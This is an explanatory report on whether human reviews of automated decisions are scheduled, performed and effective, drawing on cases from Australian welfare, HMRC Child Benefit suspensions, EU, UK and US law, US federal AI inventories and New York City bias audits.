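# Human review of automated decisions: whether scheduled reviews are performed and effective

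## What is human review of an automated decision, and when does it count as done?

In human review of an automated decision, a person with the power to change the decision examines it. An automated decision is a decision or action that software produces and that takes effect unless a person changes it, such as stopping a benefit, refusing an insurance claim or closing a platform account. The software may be a short list of fixed rules, a trained model or an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to do things such as run commands, edit files or send messages. Organisations that use such software often promise that a person will check its work. A case from the Australian benefit system shows how such a promise can fail even though no one withdraws it.

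Australians who receive unemployment payments must apply for jobs, attend appointments and complete similar tasks. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a reasonable excuse face a series of penalties. The third penalty cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. Until April 2022 the law required officials to impose these penalties. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, had to decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse and, if not, whether cancellation was the right response in the circumstances.

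The computer system did not change. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), when an official saw no reasonable excuse, they recorded the failure and the software immediately cancelled the payment. Officials did not consider the second question, and the software gave them no way to do so. Between April 2022 and July 2024, 964 people lost their payments in this way, unlawfully in the Ombudsman's view. This happened because, in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which writes the policy, the policy team assumed that the lawyers understood the automation, while the lawyers assumed that the policy team understood the amendment. DEWR paused these cancellations in July 2024. It restarted two other parts of the penalty scheme on 26 October 2026 and expects the remaining parts to resume in early 2027.

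The amended law created a scheduled review, one that a law, policy or procedure says a person will carry out at a set time or for a set share of cases. A performed review is one in which a person examined the case or system. In Australia, a person handled every file and examined the excuse, but nobody examined whether to cancel.

The Australian software plainly took the final step itself, but in other cases it is harder to say whether software or a person did. In August 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, began suspending Child Benefit payments to parents whose flight records suggested that they had left the country. The Home Office, the interior ministry, matched claimants against airline data, and HMRC asked those it suspended for proof of residence. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC suspended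 payments to 23,794 claimants, and that 59% of them later turned out to be eligible or to have payroll records that cleared them. HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because its staff suspended each payment.

The strength of that defence depends on what the staff did before they took the step. In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), Wagner uses the term quasi-automation for an otherwise automated process in which people serve as a rubber stamp. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, calls it a common but flawed assumption that a decision is not automated if a human supervises the system (*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, 2025). Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it ran on its own. Some laws determine whether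 a decision is automated by testing for meaningful human involvement, which means asking whether a person shaped the decision or only approved the software's output.

### Four kinds of review

Reviews differ in when they happen and what the reviewer looks at. HMRC's programme included all four of the usual kinds at one time or another.

The earliest form of human review is approval before a decision takes effect. In a 2024 pilot, experienced HMRC staff checked payroll tax records for claimants whose travel data suggested they had left the country, before anyone opened an enquiry. If the records pointed to a continuing job in Britain, the payments continued. The check removed 527 matches, about one in eight. It was needed because the travel data had known gaps. They recorded intended journeys, so a cancelled holiday could look like a departure. In the pilot they also covered only flights,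 so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry could look like an emigrant. The EDPS considers this the stage where oversight can matter most, because the reviewer can intervene before the decision affects anyone.

Review on request happens after the decision, when the affected person objects. A parent who lost Child Benefit could ask HMRC for a "mandatory reconsideration" and could then appeal. This review covers only the decisions that people contest, so it depends on people knowing they can object and having the time and documents to do it.

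A reviewer can also check how colleagues or software handled a sample of cases, whether or not anyone has complained. When HMRC restarted its programme in March 2026, a separate team checked the handling of every case. This is unusual, and HMRC could do it because it had capped new enquiries at 50 a week.

Each of these is a case review, a person's examination of one decision. A system review is a periodic examination of how an automated system performs over many decisions, and some faults are visible only at that level. The Home Office searched for absences over the previous 12 months in the pilot, but over five years in the rollout. HMRC had not planned the change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of records that matched looked much the same as before. A caseworker might have wondered about an odd date in one file, such as an absence that ended before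 the child was born, but could hardly have inferred from it that the search rule had changed. HMRC's internal auditors reviewed the whole programme in December 2025, but this was an unscheduled review, requested by managers who already knew that something had gone wrong. The cross-government board that oversees such data sharing has since introduced a scheduled system review, an annual check in which bodies must declare any changes to their process.

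### Scheduled, performed and effective

"There is human review" can mean that somebody planned a review, that somebody carried one out, or that it did some good. Each claim relies on different records, and organisations tend to have more records of planned reviews than of reviews being carried out or doing any good.

A statute, written procedure or calendar entry is enough to show that a review was scheduled. Showing that a reviewer performed it requires traces of the examination, such as how long the reviewer spent, which documents they opened and what reasons they recorded. A signature is weak evidence because a reviewer can sign an unread file. Time spent is better evidence because it limits how much the reviewer could have examined. Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU border agency, that border guards have an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and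 doubts that they would have much longer to assess an automated system's output. Time per decision is the right kind of figure to ask for, although Wagner's point is an inference from workload, not a measurement of reviews.

Showing that a review was effective also requires a record of which errors were found and corrected, and when. The EDPS calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, a standard that covers fairness and accountability as well as accuracy. It is easier to test a narrower definition, under which a review is effective if it is performed, finds errors and gets them corrected. Even for this definition, the records are often incomplete. HMRC knew that it had automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November 2025, but could not tell the National Audit Office how long reinstatement took on average.

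A review can pass one of these tests and fail the next. DEWR and Services Australia carried out quality checks on their penalty system, but the checks were ineffective on one point because they did not pick up the unlawful cancellations. HMRC's payroll check failed less obviously, because it stayed in the procedure but came after payments had stopped. Officials had planned to use experienced staff for the rollout, but these staff were not yet available, so HMRC took on temporary staff instead. At a workshop in May 2025, officials judged the check too complicated for the new staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry. When problems emerged, HMRC trained the new staff to run a simplified version on the open cases, which cleared 22% of them.

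The order matters because people can stop or undo an automated action only for a limited time, called the reversal period. In the first rollout, HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. Since March 2026, claimants have had at least a month to reply before any suspension.

### Three rates, and why a low override rate proves little

Three percentages turn up again and again in discussions of human review, and each has a different denominator.

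- The **override rate** is the share of reviewed decisions that the reviewer changes, rightly or wrongly.
- The **catch rate** is the share of wrong decisions put before a reviewer that the reviewer identifies as wrong.
- The **overturn rate** is the share of appealed decisions that are changed on appeal.

Organisations quote the override rate most, probably because they can read it directly from their own systems. On its own, it is little help in judging either the software or the reviewers. Suppose one office's software is wrong in 1% of cases, and its reviewers correct every error. A second office's software is wrong in 10% of cases, and its reviewers correct a tenth of the errors. If neither group changes a correct decision, both offices report an override rate of 1%, even though the second office's reviewers miss nine errors in ten.

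An organisation can tell the two apart only if it knows the error rate. It can measure this by having independent experts decide a sample of cases afresh, or by using seeded test cases, which contain a known error and are placed among real cases to see whether reviewers notice it. Sometimes later events reveal the error rate, as in HMRC's pilot, where full enquiries after the payroll check established who was entitled to the money. Of the 4,183 matches that HMRC investigated, 1,938 concerned people who proved eligible or whom the payroll check had cleared. The check had picked out 527 of those. Its override rate was therefore 13% and its catch rate about 27%, assuming that everyone it cleared was entitled. Part of the shortfall arose because payroll records do not cover the self-employed, as HMRC knew, and was not the reviewers' fault.

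Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough, can also lead reviewers to miss errors in plain view. The EDPS cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool as a classic case. Durham Constabulary, an English police force, deployed it in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision and frequently followed the tool. Frequent agreement, like a low override rate, could result from automation bias or from accurate scores. Without knowing how often the tool was wrong, nobody can say how much of the agreement was due to bias.

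The overturn rate has a different weakness, because it covers only decisions that somebody appealed, and people with strong cases or good advice may be more likely to appeal. A high overturn rate can therefore occur when the overall error rate is low, or when it is high but few people contest the errors. The rate also becomes available late. In April 2026, months after the first rollout ended, HMRC still had 507 open cases in which it had first found the claimant ineligible and then reopened the enquiry on request.

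### From errors made to errors corrected

For a review to undo a wrong decision, a person has to examine it, recognise the error and get it changed. Each step loses some of the errors, and the losses multiply. Take 10,000 automated decisions, of which 500 are wrong. Reviewers examine 60% of the decisions, catch 40% of the errors they see, and 80% of the errors they catch lead to a correction. The share of all errors corrected is

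0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.192,

or about 19%. That is 96 of the 500.

| Step | Share that passes | Wrong decisions remaining in the chain | Failures that lower the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person examines the decision | 60% | 300 | Skipped or postponed reviews, too few staff, a sample that misses the risky cases |
| The reviewer recognises the error | 40% | 120 | Automation bias, too little time, missing documents |
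| Someone corrects it | 80% | 96 | No authority to override, findings that nobody acts on, a reversal period that has run out |

Four errors in five remain uncorrected, even though none of the three percentages looks disastrous. The table also helps locate the step at which real reviews failed. When HMRC removed the payroll check from the early stage of its process, the first share for that stage fell to zero. The last step failed in England in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. An external advisory group looked at the work but, as the EDPS notes, had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

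Improving the step with the lowest share does the most to increase corrections. In the example, the number of errors corrected would rise to 160 if reviewers examined every decision, 120 if every error they caught led to a correction, and 240 if they recognised every error in the decisions they examined, with the other two shares unchanged in each case. An organisation that responds to criticism by reviewing more cases may therefore be improving the wrong step.

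The first share should be the proportion of wrong decisions that reach a reviewer, which equals the 60% only if reviewers pick cases without regard to risk. If staff know which cases tend to go wrong, and the same number of reviews therefore covers 450 of the 500 errors, the number of errors corrected rises to 144. If reviewers start with the easy files and reach only 150 of the errors, it falls to 48.

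The 96 is also a gross figure, because reviewers in the example see 5,700 correct decisions as well as 300 wrong ones, and they will sometimes change a correct one. If they change 1% of the correct decisions, they introduce 57 new errors, and the net gain falls to 39. If they change 2%, they introduce 114, and the organisation ends up with more wrong decisions than it would have had without review.

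## What reviews do laws and policies require?

Laws on human review mostly govern the first step of review, in which a person examines the decision. None of the main laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Some require only that a review be possible, or that people can get one if they ask. Others make review compulsory for certain decisions, or require a review of the system at set intervals. Colorado has added a rule about who must prove that a person exercised independent judgement.

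### Reviews that must be possible

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Because this review happens only on request, an organisation can comply without performing any reviews if nobody asks for one.

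Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it in February 2026, chiefly with Articles 22A to 22C. The change ended the general ban on letting software alone take significant decisions. Organisations may now do so on most legal grounds, though stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22C, people keep the right to obtain human intervention on request, and organisations must inform them about the decision and let them make representations and contest it. Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told a parliamentary committee that the government's approach and the new Act had "decimated" protections against automated decisions, Computer Weekly reports.

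Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can complain to online platforms about decisions such as the removal of a post or the suspension of an account. Article 20 requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, "not solely on the basis of automated means", but the Act does not require human involvement in the original decision.

The law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many recruitment and credit-scoring tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to detect anomalies, override an output and interrupt the system. A system could meet this design requirement even if nobody had ever used its override. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight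 to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment.

### Reviews that must happen

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, requires human review before employers act on certain automated outputs. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with supporting information, such as personnel records, work product or witness interviews. Employers may not use an output that the reviewer cannot corroborate or judges inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

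SB 947 stops a decision unless the reviewer finds support for it, whereas most review procedures let a decision stand unless the reviewer finds fault with it. A reviewer therefore cannot approve a dismissal under SB 947 by doing nothing. The support may be weak, however, because a manager's evaluation may itself rest on the productivity figures that produced the warning. The reviewer would then be checking the system's output against its own data. Enforcement is also modest, with penalties of at most $500 per violation and no right for workers to sue.

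Two other sets of rules reserve some decisions for people. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, requires a person to make the final decision when a department has rated the system's likely impact as high or very high.

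### Reviews at set intervals

The Platform Work Directive also requires a system review. Platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers "regularly, and in any event every two years", with workers' representatives taking part. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps, such as modifying the system or ending its use. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so a first evaluation may not be due until late 2028, even in countries that met the deadline.

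Canadian departments must publish an impact assessment before using a system and then update the assessment on a schedule, but they choose the interval.

The United States loosened its review rule for federal agencies in 2025. Memorandum M-24-10, which the White House budget office issued in March 2024, required at least yearly human review of AI that affected people's rights or safety, and another review after any significant change. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, replaced it on 3 April 2025. The new memorandum keeps periodic human review for "high-impact" AI but drops the yearly minimum, which makes it hard for anyone outside the agency to show that a review is late. Agencies must also arrange an independent review before an official accepts the risks of a high-impact use,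 and must have a plan to stop using a system that performs badly.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies from 1 January 2027. It entitles people to a review on request, and the rules made under it reward organisations that can prove a person judged the case independently.

| Rule | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention on request, for most permitted decisions taken solely by software | May 2018 |
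| UK Articles 22A to 22C | Human intervention on request, for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | February 2026 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints | February 2024 for most platforms |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee and override high-risk systems | December 2027 for uses such as recruitment |
| California SB 947 | A person corroborates the output before discipline or dismissal | July 2027 |
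| Platform Work Directive | A person decides on account suspensions; evaluation every two years | National laws due December 2026 |
| Canada's directive | A person makes high-impact decisions; scheduled updates of the impact assessment | April 2020 |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Periodic human review of high-impact AI, with no fixed interval | Issued April 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Human review on request; a presumption that a score the organisation saw influenced the decision | January 2027 |

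### The "solely automated" loophole

Suppose a lender's software refuses 1,000 loan applications. If no person is involved, Article 22 applies, and each applicant can normally demand that someone review the decision. If an employee opens the list of refusals and clicks "confirm", the lender can argue that the decisions were not *solely* automated, so applicants have no right to a human review. A token review takes almost no effort and can remove the duty to provide a real one. This is why Wagner's quasi-automation matters legally, as does HMRC's argument that it had not used automated decision-making because its staff suspended each payment.

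European regulators' joint guidelines of February 2018, which the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) quotes in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, warn that an organisation cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If someone routinely applies a software-generated profile without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. For human involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The UK has since put the test into statute. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

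"Meaningful" review is hard to define in practice. The AEPD looks at whether reviewers have the authority to change the outcome, understand the system, can disagree without repercussions, and have the information and time they need. As an example of too little time, it describes a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each, every day. Over an eight-hour day, that comes to about 21 pages a minute. Nobody with that workload could review the decisions meaningfully, however able they were.

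California's privacy regulations, which are separate from SB 947, contain a shorter test that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) lists three requirements: the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, weigh it with other relevant information, and have the power to decide differently as a result. If a reviewer meets all three, the rules on automated decisions do not apply.

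These tests matter because organisations tend to overrate their own reviews. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, examined how employers use recruitment software that scores candidates. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most employers believed that the tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers saw the scores and chose who went forward. The ICO found that in practice these employers were using the tools to make solely automated decisions. In one ICO case study, the software marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager formally makes them.

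So one recruitment round can include both human and automated decisions. The successful candidate gets a human decision, while a low-scoring candidate, who most needs the protection, gets an automated one. An average for the whole process, such as the time a manager spends per candidate, would hide this difference. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, plans an enforcement action on recruitment for 2027.

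The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has restricted another way around Article 22, which is to split the work between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the figure to banks. When a bank refused a loan, SCHUFA could say that it had only supplied a number, and the bank could say that its own staff had decided. In case C-634/21, decided on 7 December 2023, the court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. The court was concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and so could not explain it to the applicant.

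Since the SCHUFA ruling, Article 22 can apply even when a bank employee handles the application after the score is produced. Whether it does depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score. In the German case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. If staff follow the score in, say, 80% of cases, a court would need to know what they did in each of those cases, and a refused applicant has no access to that information.

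The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said in its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form their own view rather than simply follow the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers also need the power to act on that view in the time available. The report recommends an AI Bill but does not bind the government. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline for a response passed without any commitments.

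### Colorado's burden of proof

Colorado's law covers any technology whose output "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or insurance. The output must be more than a minor factor and must affect the outcome. The law does not use the word "solely", so software that meets this test is covered even when a person makes the decision. After an adverse outcome, the person affected can ask for a meaningful human review. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". The organisation has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

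The statute leaves open how anyone would establish that a score influenced a decision. The state's Attorney General adopted rules on this on 19 November 2026. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the central one: if software produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, the rules presume that it materially influenced the outcome. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker

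- carried out an independent review of substantial information other than the output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority and the subject knowledge to conduct their own review; or
- reached a decision that was not consistent with the output.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence that the manager read the samples and held the interviews. If the manager just hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer has no evidence to rebut the presumption.

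One of two versions in an earlier draft, the Colorado Attorney General's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), included another option. An employer could rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker never saw the output. Hiding the score until the reviewer has reached a view is a simple way to make the review independent, and it is easier to prove than a state of mind.

An employer that cannot rebut the presumption can still comply with the law by following the Act's procedures, which include explaining the software's role to a rejected candidate within 30 days. If the candidate asks for a human review, the employer must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, without using AI. An employer that wants to stay outside the Act has a reason to record what its reviewers read and how long they took. The Act requires organisations to keep compliance records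 for three years but gives little guidance on documenting reviews, since its examples of records, such as version numbers and change logs, concern the software.

Colorado's rules were not yet final in early December 2026. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over the law's predecessor. A court order suspends enforcement of the law until two weeks after the judge rules. Once enforcement is allowed, only the Attorney General can bring a case, and organisations get 60 days to correct a violation.

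### Objections about cost and delay

Business groups object most to the October draft's presumption that an output influenced a decision if the reviewer had seen the output and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that this presumption "conflates correlation with causation". It would apply even to a trained reviewer who reached the same answer independently, and Crenshaw concludes that employers would have less incentive to conduct human review at all.

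Crenshaw is right that a reviewer's agreement with the system proves little, for the same reason that it proved little about the police officers in Durham. But an employer whose reviewer worked independently can rebut the presumption by describing what the reviewer read. The main burden is keeping the evidence. If that takes more work than following the Act's procedures, an employer may well decide that a careful review before the decision is not worth the trouble, in which case Crenshaw's worry about incentives is partly justified.

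Few figures exist for the cost. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' trade group, cites one member's internal estimate of four to six months of work and more than $200,000 for about 10 to 15 covered adverse employment decisions a year (AFSA, 2026). That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year, although set-up costs would be spread over more decisions later. The estimate comes from a single unnamed company and appears in a lobbying letter, but Crenshaw notes that the state has published no cost analysis of its own. Crenshaw also asks for the duties to begin no earlier than twelve months after the final rules appear.

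Another trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants a narrower law. CCIA (2026) points out that California's privacy rules apply only where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, a much higher threshold than Colorado's. Fewer employers would have duties under California's threshold, but people would again argue over whether a human was really involved in the decision, and rejected candidates would again be unable to see the evidence.

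Employers in Britain can either rely on meaningful human involvement in hiring decisions or declare the decisions automated and offer the Article 22C safeguards. If they rely on human involvement, the ICO expects it for every candidate, not only those with high scores. Under the safeguards, a person examines only the contested decisions. This is likely to be much cheaper for an employer with thousands of applicants, but it leaves errors that nobody contests uncorrected.

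Green (2022), whose work Crick summarises, examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that these policies often rely on people for oversight that evidence suggests they cannot do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

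## Are periodic reviews of automated systems carried out on schedule?

Outsiders can check system reviews more easily than case reviews, because the rule usually requires the organisation to publish something by a set date. The best evidence comes from two American rules: an April 2026 deadline for federal agencies and a yearly audit requirement for employers in New York City. Some organisations met their deadlines, while others published late, published nothing, or decided that the rule did not cover their software.

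### The federal deadline of 3 April 2026

M-25-21, the White House memorandum on federal AI, gave agencies 365 days to apply a set of safeguards to "high-impact" AI or stop using it. AI use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had more than a year to prepare, though, because the previous memorandum set similar requirements from December 2024, according to Just Security.

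Four of the safeguards are forms of system review. An agency must test the system before using it, assess its likely effects, have it reviewed by someone who did not help develop it, and monitor it for harm once it is in use. The other safeguards cover staff training, fail-safes, appeals and feedback from users.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which issued the memorandum, also decided what agencies had to publish. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) required them to post an inventory of their AI uses by 28 January 2026 and then update it to reflect the April deadline. For each deployed high-impact use, the inventory has nine fields on safeguards, seven of which are multiple-choice questions, such as whether the agency has completed an impact assessment. None of the nine covers when a review took place or what it found, and the monitoring field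 covers only whether a process exists. An agency could therefore fill in every field without showing that anyone had examined the system since it went live.

The federal technology news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include tools that help to review colonoscopy results and breast exams. The department had retired four other uses or moved them back to development. Those four also count as compliance, because the memorandum requires agencies to withdraw systems that are not ready. The Department of Labor said it had met every requirement and had paused or ended any use that fell short. Labor had much less to do, since its new inventory listed only one high-impact use,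 a tool that removes personal information from documents.

Other agencies complied only in part. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The State Department had retired one high-impact use and gave no information about an appeal process for the remaining two. The one deployed high-impact use at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not yet meet all the requirements. The General Services Administration said it had not had to end any use for non-compliance, but its inventory did not sort uses by risk, so outsiders could not tell whether any needed the safeguards.

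The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an update. This does not prove that they skipped the reviews, but there was other evidence of a gap at the Justice Department, where the FBI had nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reported before the deadline that the FBI had not completed the required impact assessments. A partial government shutdown had limited Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days, which was a possible excuse. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, rejected it, saying that "people knew this deadline was coming up."

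### Homeland Security's late update

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted its updated AI inventory in July 2026, more than three months late. In the update, DHS had generally filled in the safeguard fields for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The department has more than 50 such uses at various stages.

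Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, asked what had been happening with these systems between April and July. The inventory gives no dates for the safeguards, so the July entries do not show whether they were in place by 3 April. If they were, DHS was late only in documenting them; otherwise, it should have stopped using the tools until they were in place.

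Some of the July changes removed information. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), part of DHS, began operating an automated licence-plate reader in September 2025. In January, ICE marked all of the reader's safeguards as in progress. In July, it relabelled the reader a pilot and deleted those entries, without giving a reason. Pilots limited in scale and duration are exempt from the minimum safeguards, although agencies are still supposed to apply them where practicable.

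The update also showed that an earlier entry had been out of date. In January, ICE had listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed, but the July entry gave a start date of June 2025. The tool had therefore been in use for about a year before the public inventory recorded it, and during that time nobody relying on the inventory could have known that the tool's safeguards were due.

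### Leaving the high-impact category

An agency that reclassifies a use as not high-impact no longer has to complete the safeguards. In April, the Energy Department reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The EPA reclassified a records management system. Some of these decisions may well be correct, since a general office assistant, for instance, need not be a principal basis for any decision about a person's rights.

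The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) labeled two of its nearly 450 AI uses high impact, compared with 23% of uses at DHS, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* HHS listed both as not yet deployed, so it did not have to complete the safeguard fields for either in April. But in its entry for one of them, an identity-checking tool for its health insurance agency, HHS stated that a contractor had begun using the tool in 2024.

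HHS had also given a lower classification to software that handles information about the parents of children separated from them at the border. Staff use it to find missing details in the notices that border officials send. HHS reasoned that the software only extracts data points and is not a principal basis for any decision. The definition can be read that way, but an extraction error could still delay a search for missing information about a child's parent. Anex-Ries suspects HHS of an "opportunistic reading" to avoid safeguards, and notes that the published justification is two sentences long. FedScoop found it unclear whether HHS had misclassified anything.

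Agencies may reclassify uses at their own discretion, and they have an incentive to downgrade them, because a high-impact use requires nine completed fields and a downgraded one requires much less. US Customs and Border Protection had filled in the safeguard sections for a mobile identity tool for travellers, but it erased those sections when it downgraded the tool and published no justification. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, called this possibly "the most troubling entry in the set", because it removed evidence of work the agency had already done. DHS did explain its downgrade of a visa database that officers search, and it reclassified one airport security tool as high-impact.

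More AI uses may leave the high-impact category or never enter it. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably does not count as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

An agency can also report no high-impact uses because it has not looked for them properly. The Small Business Administration (SBA) reported none in April. Five months later, its inspector general found that it had no process for identifying them and had never convened its AI governance board, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The inventory also left out a $300,000 pilot with the software company Palantir to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA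 managers disagreed, even though the model could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The managers did accept all six recommendations, including one to create a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

### What auditors found inside agencies

The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration asked the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for the documents supporting its inventory entries, to see how staff had checked the data behind high-impact AI. The IRS had documents describing its test procedures for one of five uses and no testing documentation for the other four, FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) reports. IRS managers said that staff had carried out the checks but had not prioritized documenting them. The reviews may therefore have been performed, but nobody can verify what they covered or repeat them in the same way. The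 IRS also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after the federal deadline.

In another 2026 audit, the same inspector general found that the IRS had never analysed its chatbot and live chat applications. Bramwell writes in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that the agency had no performance measures for them and that the data it collected was unreliable. The IRS could not have learned much from a late review about the chatbots' earlier performance, because it had no usable data from that period.

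These problems are older than the current memorandum. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the inventories of 20 agencies and found complete information in only five. It told at least six agencies to plan how they would bring their AI into line with a 2020 executive order or retire it. When GAO checked between May and July 2024, none of the six had fully done so. Three of them, Commerce, DHS and HHS, were also among the five departments with no public update in April 2026. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required by the main federal AI rules of the time. The true share could be higher, because agencies may have taken some of the unverified actions without publicly documenting them.

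One likely cause is a shortage of staff. Langevin argues that M-25-21 leaves agencies to build their own compliance procedures, which favours those with money and technical staff. In October 2026 an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the AI loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). The number of systems to review matters less than one might expect. Veterans Affairs completed its entries for 90 uses, while the SBA had listed only seven uses in all, each at an early stage, and still had no way to tell which were high-impact.

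### New York City's yearly bias audits

The federal deadline applied to agencies' first round of reviews, while New York City's Local Law 144 requires a review every year. Since July 2023, employers in the city have been barred from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool.

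The audit compares how groups fare. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's *impact ratio* is their rate divided by the highest group's rate:

0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

Federal regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply with the law whatever its ratio, as long as it publishes the figures.

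Few employers have published audit reports. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found 116 audits in more than a year of searching. These covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants.

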